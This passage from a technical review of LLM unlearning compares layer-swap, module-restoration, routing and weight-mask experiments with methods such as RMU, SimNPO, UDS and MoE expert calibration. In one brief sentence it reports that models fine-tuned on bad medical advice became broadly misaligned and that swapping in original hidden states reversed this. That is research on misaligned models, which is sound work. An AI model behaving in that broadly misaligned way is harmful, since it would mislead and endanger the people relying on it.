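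| Original model with some unlearned layers put in | 64–66 (any one), 30 (layers 6–8) | 62–65 (any one), 24 (layers 6–8) | 57 (the most damaging eight in a row) |

For RMU, restoring the original model's states at layer 6 recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, even though the edited layers 7 and 8 still ran. RMU thus behaves much like method C. Inserting any one of the edited layers into the original model does no harm, but inserting all three reproduces the forgetting.

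Layers 1 to 5 are identical in the two models, so the original model's states at layer 6 differ from the RMU model's only because of the edit to layer 6. Exchanging the states there is equivalent to restoring that layer's original down projection, and the two measurements agree. Restoring layer 7 instead, with layer 6 still edited, works almost as well, so most of the answers don't depend on the original weights of any one edited layer. One explanation is that the facts survive elsewhere and that it takes several edited layers to mask them. Layers 6 and 7 might instead both have stored the same facts, but that explanation is less simple.

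Restoring layer 8 recovers only about half of the loss, which suggests that the edited layers also depend on one another. Layers 7 and 8 were trained on states that layer 6 had already altered, so they may contribute much less to the disturbance once layer 6 is restored.

The model unlearned with ELM recovered more gradually, and full recovery required original states from nearly all the edited layers. Gandikota and colleagues found that both ELM and RMU gave hidden states abnormal lengths in the early layers on forget text. The lengths returned to normal in the middle layers after ELM but stayed abnormal through the final layer after RMU.

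### Where SimNPO's forgetting comes from

Sharma and Trivedi describe the fully fine-tuned SimNPO model as highly sensitive to the exchange. Its accuracy rose gradually, reached the original level between layers 11 and 13, and stayed there for all later exchanges. MMLU accuracy hardly changed. The curve is less precise than RMU's because SimNPO had forgotten less. On the 100 questions used for the curve, the original model scored 70% and SimNPO 53%, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score.

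In the opposite exchange, putting SimNPO's layers into the original model suppressed the answers as much as in the unlearned model only once the first 16 of the 32 layers were included. SimNPO's changes after layer 13 therefore don't suppress the answers by themselves, and its changes after layer 16 aren't needed.

That is stronger evidence than the hidden-state curves from refusal training, which diverged most near the output. But it comes from a single model that still answered 46% of the questions, so SimNPO might affect other parts of the model when trained on other data or for longer.

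### Reversal and localization

A reversal at layer $k$ could mean that all the relevant changes are in the first $k$ layers, or that the later layers also changed but can't produce the new behaviour from the original states. To establish localization, Sharma and Trivedi also require that the fine-tuned model's first $k$ layers produce the new behaviour when the remaining layers come from the original model. RMU and ELM approximately meet this condition, but SimNPO's effect is more spread out across layers.

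In other kinds of fine-tuning, the layers where a change can be reversed can differ greatly from the layers that produce it. Sharma and Trivedi took models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice and replaced their states with those of the original model. Doing this fairly early in the network removed the misalignment, but creating it in the original model required most of the fine-tuned layers.

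The sizes of the weight changes did not reliably predict where a reversal would occur. This was tested on 29 combinations of model and trained behaviour, such as refusal and sycophancy, none of which involved unlearning. The depth of the reversal had a correlation of 0.35 with the location of the largest weight change, which could be chance ($p = 0.061$).

The choice of trainable weights mattered more. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. After LoRA training, substituting the original model's states at layers 12 to 20 of 32 reversed the refusals. After full fine-tuning, the substitution reversed them only at layer 30 or 31, or not at all, and the output at those layers was mostly incoherent.

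### Whether the original model supplies the answer

Sharma and Trivedi caution that recovery after an exchange doesn't show that the unlearned model kept the knowledge, because the original model may have supplied it. To test this, they gave the original model each question with its answer options in a different order, then put the resulting states into the unlearned model. With the exchange at layer 6, the RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the new order 60.6% of the time and the letter that was correct in its own prompt 12.6% of the time. The ELM and SimNPO models behaved similarly. They conclude that the original model's states carry the answer.

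The equality with a joined model suggests a weaker conclusion. When the exchange covers every position, the later layers receive nothing from the unlearned model's own prompt and can only answer the reordered question. The original states might contain the answer, or an undisturbed version of the question from which the unlearned model's later layers retrieve the answer. For RMU at layer 6, the second possibility is more likely because only two of the 26 layers that follow differ from those of the original model.

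Replacing the state of only the last token, or of the last five, left the RMU and ELM models at their unlearned accuracy. This result also fits either possibility, because the later layers still attend to disturbed states at the other positions.

Interventions that use only the unlearned model are more informative. Sharma and Trivedi subtracted the unlearned model's average hidden state on MMLU questions from its average on WMDP biology questions, then removed the resulting direction from its states at one layer. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 31.0% to 48.9% for the RMU model and from 24.1% to 39.4% for the ELM model, recovering roughly half and over a third of the accuracy lost to unlearning, with no loss on MMLU. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

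Another approach is to train a decoder on the unlearned model's hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains one for each layer on some of the forget questions and tests it on others. It finds that forgotten content can remain decodable even from models that fail the usual tests. However, a decoder can extract information that the model's later layers would not use, so the model can't always use the knowledge that a decoder finds.

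### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the full model, and use the result to calculate an Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). They test it on TOFU, where they can use a retain model to define how much damage ideal unlearning should cause.

For each forget question, they mark the key phrase in the true answer, such as "historical fiction" in a statement about an author's genre. They feed every model the question and the true answer, and compute the score from the log-probability $s_t$ that the model assigns to each token $t$ of the key phrase, given the true text before it.

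The first stage sets a baseline. At layer $l$, Lee and colleagues copy the retain model's hidden states into the full model at the positions that predict the key phrase. The baseline is the average drop in log-probability over the phrase's $T$ tokens:

$$\Delta_l^{S1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t^{\text{full}} - s_t^{S1}\right)$$

A large drop means the full model's states at this layer contain information about the answer that the retain model's states lack. Only layers with a drop above 0.05 count towards the score.

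In the second stage, the unlearned model supplies the states instead, which gives $\Delta_l^{S2}$. Each layer then has an erasure ratio, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_l = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{S2}}{\Delta_l^{S1}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The score for one question is the average ratio, weighted by the baseline drops:

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{S1}\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{S1}}$$

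The model's score is the average over all questions. A score of 0 means the unlearned states work as well as the full model's own, and a score of 1 means they do at least as much damage as the retain model's.

Lee and colleagues give the values for the "historical fiction" question in a Llama model with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, which they trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" replies.

| Layer | $\Delta^{S1}$ | $\Delta^{S2}$ | Erasure ratio | Erasure ratio from the logit lens |
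|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, the retain model's states lower the average log-probability by 1.299, which multiplies the typical probability of a key token by $e^{-1.299}$, or 0.27. The unlearned model's states multiply it by $e^{-0.299}$, or 0.74. The erasure ratio is 0.299/1.299 = 0.230. At layer 7, the unlearned states raise the probability slightly, so the ratio would be negative and is clipped to 0.

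The question's score is 0.209, compared with 0.801 when the drops are measured with the logit lens. The logit lens skips the full model's remaining layers, so it can miss an answer that those layers can still use after unlearning has shifted it into a different direction. At layer 15 no layers remain, so the two measures agree.

UDS replaces only the states at positions that predict the key phrase, so it doesn't join two complete sets of layers. The subject's tokens keep the full model's states, and later attention can still extract the answer from them. The same can happen when the retain model's states are patched in during the first stage, which partly corrects for this. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem in their TULIP experiments by putting states into a model that never learned the fact.

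UDS measures depth by where the answer has reached the positions that predict it, not by where the weights store it. In this example, the layers before layer 7 therefore contribute nothing, although early MLPs may already have retrieved the fact at the subject's tokens.

### Testing the score on 150 models

Lee and colleagues first checked that UDS detects knowledge. They trained 30 models on data that included TOFU's 10% forget set and 30 on data without it. A model from the second group had a higher UDS than one from the first in 97.1% of possible pairs. The logit lens ranked 92.7% of pairs correctly, and CKA, which Balaji and colleagues used to compare hidden states, ranked 64.8% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A UDS cutoff of 0.77 separated the two groups best. UDS also reflected partial ignorance, with a score of 0.496 for a 1-billion-parameter model that had never seen half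 of the forget set.

They then unlearned the forget set from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using eight methods with various settings, producing 150 models. They tested the stability of UDS only on models that had kept at least 80% of their general performance and that UDS classified as unlearned. UDS stayed fairly stable when they quantized these models to 4 bits or fine-tuned them on the forget set for one epoch.

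For each method, Lee and colleagues selected the settings with the best combination of forgetting, privacy and general performance, without using UDS. The scores for those settings were:

| Method | Training signal on forget data | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Copy the original predictions with the true token's score lowered | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative answer to the true one | 0.816 |
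| SimNPO | Lower the true answer's probability, without a reference model | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Push hidden states towards a random vector | 0.667 |
| NPO | Lower the true answer's probability, relative to a reference model | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | Raise the loss on the true answer | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Imitate "I don't know" replies | 0.251 |

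Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the threshold of 0.77. UNDIAL has a very poor privacy score of 0.091, compared with 0.952 for AltPO, so an outsider could easily tell that its model treated the forget data unusually.

The differences between the other methods depend heavily on the settings. Lee and colleagues suggest that SimNPO's objective drives unlearning deeper than NPO's. But when they included UDS in the selection, they chose a higher learning rate for NPO ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-5}$), and NPO's UDS rose by 0.199 to 0.818, above both the threshold and SimNPO's score in the table. A ranking based on one model per method is therefore weak evidence of how deeply each loss acts in general.

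UDS can also vary widely between question types within one model. In an IdkNLL model with an overall score of 0.076, the 21 yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while every other type, including names, book titles and biographical details, scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer but is unrelated in meaning to a name or title.

The position of the key phrase may be a better explanation. In a yes-or-no answer, the key token comes first, where the model has learned to begin its "I don't know" reply. For other questions, the model first reads a true opening such as "The author's full name is", and training on refusals may have had little effect on what follows such an opening. Comparing key phrases of the same type at different positions would help decide between the two explanations.

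### Disturbed states that look erased

The evidence for UDS comes from only the TOFU benchmark and covers only short factual phrases. Lee and colleagues have not tested it on WMDP, so its scores can't be compared directly with the results of the exchanges in Zephyr-7B. Without a retain model, the second stage alone ranks the 150 models in almost the same order as the full method (a rank correlation of 0.994), but a score no longer has a fixed meaning.

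Clipping causes a more serious problem for RMU. If the retain model's states lower the log-probability by 1 and the unlearned model's states lower it by 5, the ratio is 5 but is clipped to 1, the score for perfect unlearning, even though the unlearned states did far more damage than missing knowledge would. RMU tends to produce such states because it adds a large vector that the full model's later layers can't use either. Its score of 0.667 therefore doesn't show that it removed two thirds of the knowledge.

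RMU's score also depends on its target layer. Lee and colleagues tried target layers 5, 10 and 15, and layer 15 means training only layers 13 to 15. All the earlier states then equal the full model's and have a ratio of 0. With the baseline drops from the "historical fiction" example, ratios of 1 at layers 13 and 15 alone would still give

$$\frac{1.299 + 1.713}{0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713} = 0.71$$

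A method could therefore score 0.71 on this question without changing anything in the first 13 of the model's 16 layers. Reporting the unclipped ratio for each layer would reveal both problems. For RMU, removing the added vector from the states before patching them would also help show whether they still contain the answer.

Exchanging whole layers can't separate the effects of the modules within them, as the restoration experiments of Hong and colleagues do.

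## MLP weights compared with attention weights

When unlearning can update every module in a layer, the module whose changes cause most of the forgetting may not be the one a designer should train, because training another module can also be a good way to suppress a fact.

### Restoring one module at a time

The main evidence on where ordinary unlearning acts comes from Hong and colleagues, who restored parts of the original model in models unlearned with DPO and gradient difference. They picked ten concepts that each model knew well, such as Harry Potter for LLaMA2-7B-chat and the Olympic Games for OLMo-7B. For each concept, they trained on 6,000 passages from OLMo's pretraining data or an open replication of LLaMA's, and tested recovery with ten questions.

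Their measure, the Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS), compares the scores that the models give to every token in the vocabulary. With $z$ for these scores and MSE for the mean squared error, averaged over the questions and the next 30 generated tokens:

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{restored}},\, z_{\text{original}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{unlearned}},\, z_{\text{original}})}$$

A KRS of 1 means that the restored model matches the original exactly, and 0 means that restoration brought it no closer. Because the errors are squared, a KRS of 0.8 still leaves the typical error at $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45%, of its size before restoration, and a KRS of 0.4 leaves it at 77%. The score doesn't count correct answers, and most of the tokens it covers are unrelated to the answer.

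| Part restored | KRS when later modules can respond | KRS when the other parts stay in their unlearned state |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention states | Above 0.3, in places above 0.4 | Up to about 0.08 in LLaMA2 and 0.2 in OLMo |
| Coefficients | 0.8 or more in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more in the last three layers |
| Attention states and coefficients | Above 0.9 at its peak | — |

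The right-hand column comes from a stricter version of the experiment, reported in the paper's appendix. Restoring attention in one layer changes the input of every later MLP, so it can also bring back their coefficients. To remove this indirect effect, Hong and colleagues held the coefficients and value vectors at their unlearned values in the restored layer and all later ones. The score for restoring attention then dropped sharply, so most of its earlier benefit had come through the MLPs.

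### What restoring the coefficients can show

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it. Their evidence is good for the last few layers. Restoring the original coefficients there, while keeping the unlearned model's value vectors, produces an output close to the original, so those vectors can't have changed much in ways that affect the output.

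The evidence is weaker for earlier layers, where MLPs retrieve most facts. The copied coefficients come from the original model, which has already retrieved the answer, so a late neuron that promotes "Paris" gets back its original activation whether or not the unlearned model's early MLPs still retrieve the city. Restoring early value vectors had almost no effect, but that could also happen if the damage is spread over more than five layers or if something in later layers blocks the answer. Restoring the value vectors of all layers at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

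Nor does the experiment show which weights changed the late coefficients. With $x$ for the MLP's input, $W$ for its gate and up weights together, and primes for the unlearned model, the change in a coefficient is

$$c' - c = \left[f(x', W') - f(x, W')\right] + \left[f(x, W') - f(x, W)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of a changed input, and the second is the effect of changed weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input signal of 1 by a weight of 2. Unlearning can lower its activation from 2 to 0.2 by cutting the weight to 0.2, or by making an earlier layer cut the signal to 0.1. Restoring the old activation reverses the change in both cases, but restoring the old weight helps only if the weight was what changed.

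This makes the table's comparison unequal. Restoring value vectors reverses only the updates to one matrix in each of five layers, while restoring coefficients or attention states also reverses the effects of any earlier update that reached them. The appendix experiment blocks effects on later modules but doesn't remove the influence of earlier ones. A more even test would restore the gate and up matrices of the last three layers, and separately their attention matrices, and recompute the activations each time.

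*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes an experiment on refusal that copied attention outputs between the runs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, then restored the receiving run's own MLP outputs in later layers. On 50 prompt pairs not used to choose the layers, restoring the MLP outputs removed between 26.5% and 82.8% of the effect of copying, even though that effect started in attention. Late MLP coefficients may similarly pass on changes that unlearning made to earlier attention weights.

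Patching a single module also leaves unchanged what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. In TOFU models that had not undergone unlearning, Lee and colleagues compared patches at four places within a layer. Replacing the layer's full output had the largest effect at every depth, by a margin that grew in later layers. A small effect from patching one attention block is therefore weak evidence that attention as a whole contributes little.

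Hong and colleagues also found that, as training continued, the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions became less like its original answers, as did its answers about the target concept. They suspected that this damage to unrelated knowledge occurs because the methods suppress facts through late-layer coefficients that many answers share. But careless updates to early layers could cause the same damage, so it doesn't help locate the change.

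*MMUnlearner* (2025) maps which weights changed most when LLaVA-7B unlearned visual concepts. Under gradient ascent and NPO, these were mainly in middle MLP layers and in shallow and middle attention layers. This is evidence against a general rule that these losses mostly change late weights, but it is compatible with the changes in late coefficients that Hong and colleagues found.

### Which matrices make forgetting last

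When choosing which module to train, a designer may want forgetting that survives further training as well as an immediate drop in accuracy. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. They unlearned Python code or biology texts, retrained the model on the same material for a fixed amount of compute, and measured how high the prediction loss on that material remained. To limit side effects, they discarded runs in which the loss on retain data rose by more than 0.05, except for biology questions, where they limited the fall in MMLU accuracy instead. They tuned each method over hundreds of runs, so a poorly chosen learning rate was unlikely to decide a comparison.

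Sondej and colleagues found that training the gate projections worked best for unlearning in Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM-135M. In Pythia-14m, whose MLP has no gate, training the MLP's input matrix worked best. The attention value and output matrices and the up projection were also reasonable candidates. Training the query and key matrices or the MLP's output matrix damaged general performance so much that the researchers recommend freezing them. They couldn't test the query, key and value weights separately in Pythia-14m because the model stores them in one matrix.

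A matrix scored well if changes to it were hard to reverse and did little harm elsewhere. The largest model had about a billion parameters, so the result is narrower than a ranking of where models keep facts in both what it measured and the models it covered.

Sondej and colleagues suggest that the input side does well because it can switch neurons off. A neuron that is off adds nothing to the output, and gradient descent then has little to work with when it tries to revive the neuron. In a gated MLP, let $g$ and $u$ be the neuron's gate and up signals, $v$ its value vector, and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output. The coefficient is $c = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u$, and the gradients for the neuron's three sets of weights are

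$$\nabla_v = c\,\delta, \qquad \nabla_{\text{up}} = (v \cdot \delta)\,\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,x, \qquad \nabla_{\text{gate}} = (v \cdot \delta)\,u\,\mathrm{Swish}'(g)\,x$$

The table shows which gradients remain after three ways of silencing the same neuron.

| How unlearning silences the neuron | Value vector's gradient | Up weights' gradient | Gate weights' gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the value vector to zero | Remains | Zero | Zero |
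| Brings the up signal to zero | Zero | Remains | Zero |
| Makes the gate signal strongly negative | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero |

If unlearning erases a neuron's value vector, the neuron still activates on the forget text, so retraining can rebuild the vector directly. If unlearning removes the up signal, the up weights still receive a gradient that can restore it. Only closing the gate nearly stops learning in the value vector, the up weights and the gate weights. This would explain why the gate projection did better than the up projection, even though both help set the neuron's coefficient.

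The protection has limits. Swish never closes the gate completely. At $g = -10$, its value and slope are both about −0.0004, which almost stops plain gradient descent. But Adam rescales small gradients, so a steady one could still reopen the gate. An earlier layer can also change the neuron's input, and other neurons can take over its role. Sondej and colleagues cite work in which models quickly relearned deleted concepts using neurons with similar meanings.

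A closed gate also leaves the value vector in place. The same lack of gradient that hinders relearning stops the unlearning algorithm from erasing the rest of the neuron. Sondej and colleagues try to address this with a second copy of the model, which they keep training on the forget text. They hope this reactivates the dormant parts, so that they can use the copy's gradients to continue the erasure in the main model. But they tested recovery only by fine-tuning. Copying back the original coefficients, as Hong and colleagues did, would show whether the value vectors still produce the old output.

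### Why other methods edit the output matrix

RMU, LUNAR and the main editing methods all change the MLP's output matrix, which Sondej and colleagues would freeze. The choices differ partly because the goals do. An editing method needs to change the output for one subject immediately, whether or not the edit survives later training. Because the matrix is linear, the method can calculate that change exactly.

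Changes to the output matrix, the down projection, can be selective. In Llama2-7B, the effect of a change to the down projection can depend on 11,008 coefficients, compared with 4,096 input numbers for the gate projection, so there is at least as much room to separate forget text from other text. Editing formulas use that room to protect the coefficient patterns of existing knowledge. Unlearning by gradient descent has no such formula, which may be why it does more damage than editing when it trains the same matrix.

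### Training mostly attention

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) conflicts even more directly with the gate-projection result in its choice of modules to train. It freezes the gate and up projections, trains the attention projections in full, and trains only selected parts of the down projections. To select those parts, it scales each down-projection output up from zero in steps and measures how strongly the output affects the loss on forget answers.

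They call these outputs neurons, but each is one coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Training one therefore changes that coordinate in every value vector of the layer, rather than changing one whole value vector.

On TOFU, the procedure selected 722 of the 131,072 MLP outputs in LLaMA2-7B. That makes about 8 million MLP weights trainable, compared with 2.1 billion attention weights if all four attention matrices train, so the experiment is close to attention-only unlearning. The share of questions answered exactly right fell from 85.25% to 20% on the forget set and from 85.75% to 78% on the retain set. With the same optimizer and loss but every weight trainable, these shares fell to 10.25% and 72.25%. Restricting the MLP led to less forgetting but better retention, and the combined score hardly changed (0.796 in both cases).

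This suggests that unlearning can rely mostly on changes to attention weights, but the few MLP outputs were chosen for their influence, and Agarwal and colleagues did not repeat the run without them. The OLMo-1B results don't resolve this, because the procedure selected 90% of that model's MLP outputs.

Balaji and colleagues suppressed harmful replies by training only attention weights, while RMU and LUNAR train only MLP weights. Training either module can evidently stop a model from giving an answer, even if that module doesn't store the answer.

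### Routers and experts

Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which complicates the comparison. In each such layer, several smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the single large one. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. If $S(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, $f_j$ the function that expert $j$ computes and $p_j$ its weight, the output is

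$$y = \sum_{j \in S(x)} p_j\, f_j(x)$$

Unlearning can change what an expert computes or which experts receive a token. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two by applying gradient ascent to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on WMDP, then MMLU.

| Trained modules | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9 / 59.8 | 38.0 / 55.0 |
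| Routers and experts | 29.5 / 33.9 | 24.6 / 31.5 |
| Routers only | 25.3 / 29.8 | 23.8 / 33.2 |
| Experts only | 25.4 / 32.4 | 26.0 / 34.4 |

Training only the routers reduced WMDP accuracy to the level of guessing, although every expert kept its original weights. MMLU accuracy also fell close to guessing, so the models had lost far more than hazardous knowledge. Training only the experts had the same effect.

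Zhuang and colleagues traced the damage to changes in which experts process the tokens. In the original DeepSeek model, six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer received most of the forget tokens. During unlearning, tokens moved to other experts that had little to do with the topic, and gradient ascent then damaged those experts too. Freezing the routers did not stop this, because a router's selection also depends on the hidden state it receives, and updates to earlier experts change that state.

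In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the same in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured routing stability on retain data as the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning, divided by the number chosen before, after or both. If a layer uses eight experts and four are replaced, stability is 4/12, or 0.33. With RMU's objective, stability fell to 0.43, and freezing the routers raised it only to 0.57. Accuracy on retained knowledge was about as poor with frozen routers (32%) as without (35%).

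The paper's own method lets the routers train, but removes any part of an update that would change the score of a chosen expert on the current batch of retain data. It also stops other experts from scoring higher than the chosen ones. Stability rose to 0.96 and retained accuracy to 65%, with accuracy on the forget questions at 24%. A frozen router also meets these conditions, because its weights don't change, so the conditions alone can't explain why the method did so much better than freezing. A second version, which is easier to understand, recalculates each router after unlearning has finished, so that retain data gets its old scores despite the changed hidden states. It reached a stability of 0.99 and a retained accuracy of 66%.

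Routing also makes a retain loss uneven. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, point out that an expert learns only from the tokens it processes. Under gradient difference, its gradient is

$$\nabla = -p^f\, \bar g^f + \lambda\, p^r\, \bar g^r$$

where $p^f$ and $p^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert, and $\bar g^f$ and $\bar g^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert processes 20% of forget tokens but only 1% of retain tokens. With $\lambda = 1$ and average gradients of equal size, the push to forget is 20 times as strong as the pull to retain. Setting $\lambda$ to 20 would balance this expert, but make the retain term 20 times too strong for an expert that sees both kinds of token equally often.

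Xie and colleagues train only the experts in a mixture-of-experts model that process forget-set tokens unusually often, and they give more weight to retain-set tokens that pass through those experts. On WMDP, general performance was 9% higher than with the strongest alternative, and forgetting was comparable.

### One expert or many

Zhuang and colleagues argue for training only the expert with the highest average router score on forget data and that expert's router, with an extra loss term to keep the expert active. In DeepSeek, this left MMLU accuracy at 51.0%, compared with 46.5% for training the top six experts in one layer and 25.7% for training six experts spread over several layers. All three approaches reduced WMDP accuracy to about 25%.

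The choice of expert affected forgetting much more in Qwen than in DeepSeek. In DeepSeek with RMU, using a randomly chosen expert brought WMDP accuracy down to 27.2%, slightly lower than the 28.6% for the selected one. In Qwen, the random expert led to less forgetting, with accuracy at 35.1% compared with 25.4% for the selected one. The DeepSeek result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearning works by erasing the facts in the one expert that stores them.

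Zhu and colleagues tested whether knowledge survives in experts that the router avoids after unlearning. For forget questions whose routes had changed, they forced the unlearned model to use the original model's expert choices. With ordinary unlearning, this raised accuracy from 26% to 37%. Some of the forgetting had therefore come from rerouting alone, and the experts' weights still supported more correct answers than the model normally gave.

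They also varied the number of trained experts and the strength of the limit on routing separately:

| Limit on router changes | Experts trained | Retained accuracy (%) | Routing stability | Accuracy regained by forcing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | One | 58 | 0.89 | 8 |
| Penalty | All active experts | 47 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Strict constraint | One | 60 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Strict constraint | All active experts | 65 | 0.96 | 3 |

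Zhuang and colleagues found that training one expert preserves more general ability than training all the active experts when router changes are only penalized. Training all the active experts does better on both forgetting and general ability when routing is held nearly constant. The differences between values of 7 and 8 points are too small to interpret, since sampling error alone is at least about one point for each accuracy. The drop from 7 to 3 is more convincing and suggests that several experts had supported the forgotten answers. But forcing the old routes reverses only the change in routing. If the updated experts disturb the hidden states, as RMU is designed to do, the old routes may lead to intact knowledge that the model still can't use.

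## Masks that select which weights to train

A mask can limit unlearning more finely than freezing whole modules or experts, each of which contains millions of weights that may serve different purposes. The designer scores each weight, neuron or module, and unlearning changes only those with the highest scores. Masks often help a model keep its other abilities, but this doesn't show that the selected weights are the ones that store the unwanted facts.

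### From scores to a mask

Masked unlearning has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the forget set, and usually on the retain set, and compute a score for every weight.
2. Rank the weights and choose a share to train, such as the top 80%.
3. Set the mask $m$ to 1 for those weights and to 0 for the rest.
4. Run an ordinary unlearning method, but let it change only the weights whose mask is 1.

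With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the trained ones, the unlearned model has the weights

$$m \odot \theta + (1 - m) \odot \theta_0$$

The other weights can still change when their gradients are set to zero, for example because weight decay shrinks them. In SIMU, Agarwal and colleagues therefore apply the mask to the optimizer's two running averages and again to the finished update.

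The choice of score can change the mask completely. The table shows six weights with invented gradients, where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the sizes of the prediction loss gradients on the forget and retain sets. Each mask selects three weights.

| Weight | $g_f$ | $g_r$ | $g_f / g_r$ | In the top three by $g_f$ | In the top three by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| B | 8 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
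| C | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | No | Yes |
| E | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | No | No |
| F | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | No | Yes |

Suppose every selected weight moves by the same small distance $\delta$ in the direction that raises the forget loss, as it would under Adam with steady gradients. Training with the forget-only mask then raises the forget loss by $24\delta$ and the retain loss by up to $32\delta$. Training with the ratio mask raises the forget loss by $13\delta$ and the retain loss by at most $2.7\delta$. Training longer with the ratio mask, until the forget loss has also risen by $24\delta$, would raise the retain loss by at most about $5\delta$.

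The ratio mask includes F, which hardly affects the forget answers, and leaves out A, which affects them most. If A stored the fact, this mask would protect other knowledge partly by leaving the fact in A.

### What the gradient scores assume

In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced gradient-based masks of this kind for image models. They reasoned that large models are partly modular, so unlearning could focus on only some of the weights. SalUn ranks weights by the size of the forget gradient, like the first mask in the example. When an image classifier had to forget randomly chosen pictures, SalUn's results came within 0.2% of those from retraining without the pictures.

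This score treats any weight with a large forget gradient as worth changing, even though the weight may store nothing about the fact. The gradient may be large, for instance, because the weight carries information that every answer needs.

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2025), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, use the ratio of the two gradients instead. They add a small constant to the retain gradient so that values near zero don't produce very large scores. In one version of their method, they also add random noise to the selected weights before unlearning, because they expect small gradients in a model that has already learned the data.

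Other methods compare Fisher information, which for a single weight is the average of its squared gradients over the examples. If one example gives a gradient of 3 and another gives −3, the average gradient is zero but the Fisher information is 9, so it can detect weights that matter to individual answers even when their gradients cancel out. *MMUnlearner* selects weights by applying a threshold to the ratio of their squared gradients on the data to forget to those on the data to preserve. The data to preserve include text questions about the concepts whose images the model should forget, so the mask is meant to separate the model's visual knowledge of a concept from its textual knowledge.

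A score doesn't have to produce a yes-or-no mask. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses the Fisher ratio to set the starting values of LoRA adapters, because standard LoRA needed many steps to forget. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* subtracts only part of the change that fine-tuning on the forget set made to each weight. Apart from a small constant, one version uses the fraction

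$$\frac{g_f^2}{g_f^2 + g_r^2}$$

In the example, this would be 20% of the change to A and 98% of the change to D. The gradients come from a model that has not yet been trained on either set, so the score shows where training on the facts would initially push the weights, not where the full model stores those facts.

None of these scores measures whether the two gradients point in similar directions. MemFlex, the method in *To Forget or Not?* (2024), compares their directions over whole regions of weights. It trains a region only if the forget gradient is large and differs enough in direction from the retain gradient, with a separate threshold for each condition. Suppose a region has two weights and a forget gradient of $(3, 4)$. If the retain gradient is $(4, 3)$, the cosine similarity is 0.96, and a step along the forget gradient raises the retain loss almost as much as the forget loss.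 If the retain gradient is $(4, -3)$, the similarity is zero, and a small step along the forget gradient leaves the retain loss unchanged. Both retain gradients have length 5, so a ratio of lengths can't distinguish the two cases.

Any score that uses retain gradients also assumes that the retain set represents everything worth keeping. A weight needed for French grammar looks safe to change if the retain set contains no French. More generally, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that localized methods assume unwanted knowledge can be cleanly isolated, which is only approximately true in large models.

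### WAGLE's attribution score

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, ask how the forget loss would change if they rescaled one weight and then refitted the model to the retain set. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization contains another. Let $\epsilon$ hold one multiplier per weight, and let $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ be the forget and retain losses. The quantity to estimate is

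$$\ell_f\big(\epsilon \odot \theta^*(\epsilon)\big) - \ell_f\big(\theta^*(1)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_r(\epsilon \odot \theta)$$

Refitting the model for every weight would be far too slow. Jia and colleagues approximate the effect using the gradients and the Hessian of the retain loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. They replace the Hessian with a constant $\gamma$ times the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. For weight $i$, with the signs of the gradients now included, the score is

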